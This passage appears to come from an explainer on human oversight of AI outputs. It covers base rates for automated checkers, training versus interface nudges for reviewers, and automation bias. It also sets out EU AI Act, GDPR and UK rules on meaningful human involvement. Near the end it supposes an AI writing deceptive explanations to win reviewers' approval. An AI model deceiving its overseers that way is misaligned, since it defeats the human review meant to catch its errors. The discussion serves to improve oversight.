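Teaching people to turn percentages into counts is one example. Suppose one AI output in ten is wrong, and an automatic checker flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. In 100 outputs, the checker flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones, so only 8 of the 17 flagged outputs are wrong. From the percentages alone, many reviewers would assume that a flagged output is about 80% likely to be wrong. A reviewer who has learned this method can apply it to any checker and use it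 to question the designer's claims.

Boosts suit errors that reviewers don't know how to recognise, such as breaches of the rules for a valid emissions figure. But the workers in Beck and colleagues' study missed most of those even after a short tutorial, so a useful boost may require much more training.

Wang and Baiocchi's design could show whether an intervention is a boost or a nudge. Reviewers who have used a boost for six months and then lost it should still catch more errors than reviewers who never had it. Reviewers who lose a nudge would be more likely to fall back to the level of those who never had it.

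Boosts also have limits. Jerry wouldn't volunteer for training against a bias he doesn't think he has. Even well-trained reviewers can leave "Approve" selected at the end of a long shift, so they still need a good layout. Grundmann suggests that it might be better to improve people's habits of thought than to counter one bias with another without their knowledge, though he thinks nudging may be attractive where education fails.

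### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

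A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list of uses doesn't mention programming agents.

On a narrow reading, the duty on automation bias might require only a notice reminding overseers that they may rely too much on the AI. Blanchard and colleagues found little support for such general warnings. But the article also requires effective oversight, so a company could hardly rely on the notice alone if its own tests showed that reviewers ignored it. The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of missed errors, and neither bans nor requires any particular default, delay or highlight.

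Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to someone else, so it could include harm to a test taker whom a proctor wrongly accuses.

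An ordinary preselected button would probably not meet all these conditions, because reviewers can see it and change it, and it may not be part of what the AI system does. An AI that wrote deceptive explanations to win approval would come closer to meeting them. It remains unclear how much a cue must impair a reviewer's judgement before the impairment is "appreciable".

Data protection law addresses the problem by protecting the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Official guidelines from 2018 say that human oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and that whoever carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself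 count as a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It also lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

Neither the EU nor the UK test specifies how much a reviewer can be steered before their involvement stops being meaningful. A reviewer may have full authority to reject an AI's recommendations and still approve nearly every one because "Approve" is preselected. The approval rate alone wouldn't show whether the involvement was a token gesture. A court or regulator would need to know how often the reviewer catches the AI's mistakes, but none of these laws explicitly requires a company to measure that by planting errors.
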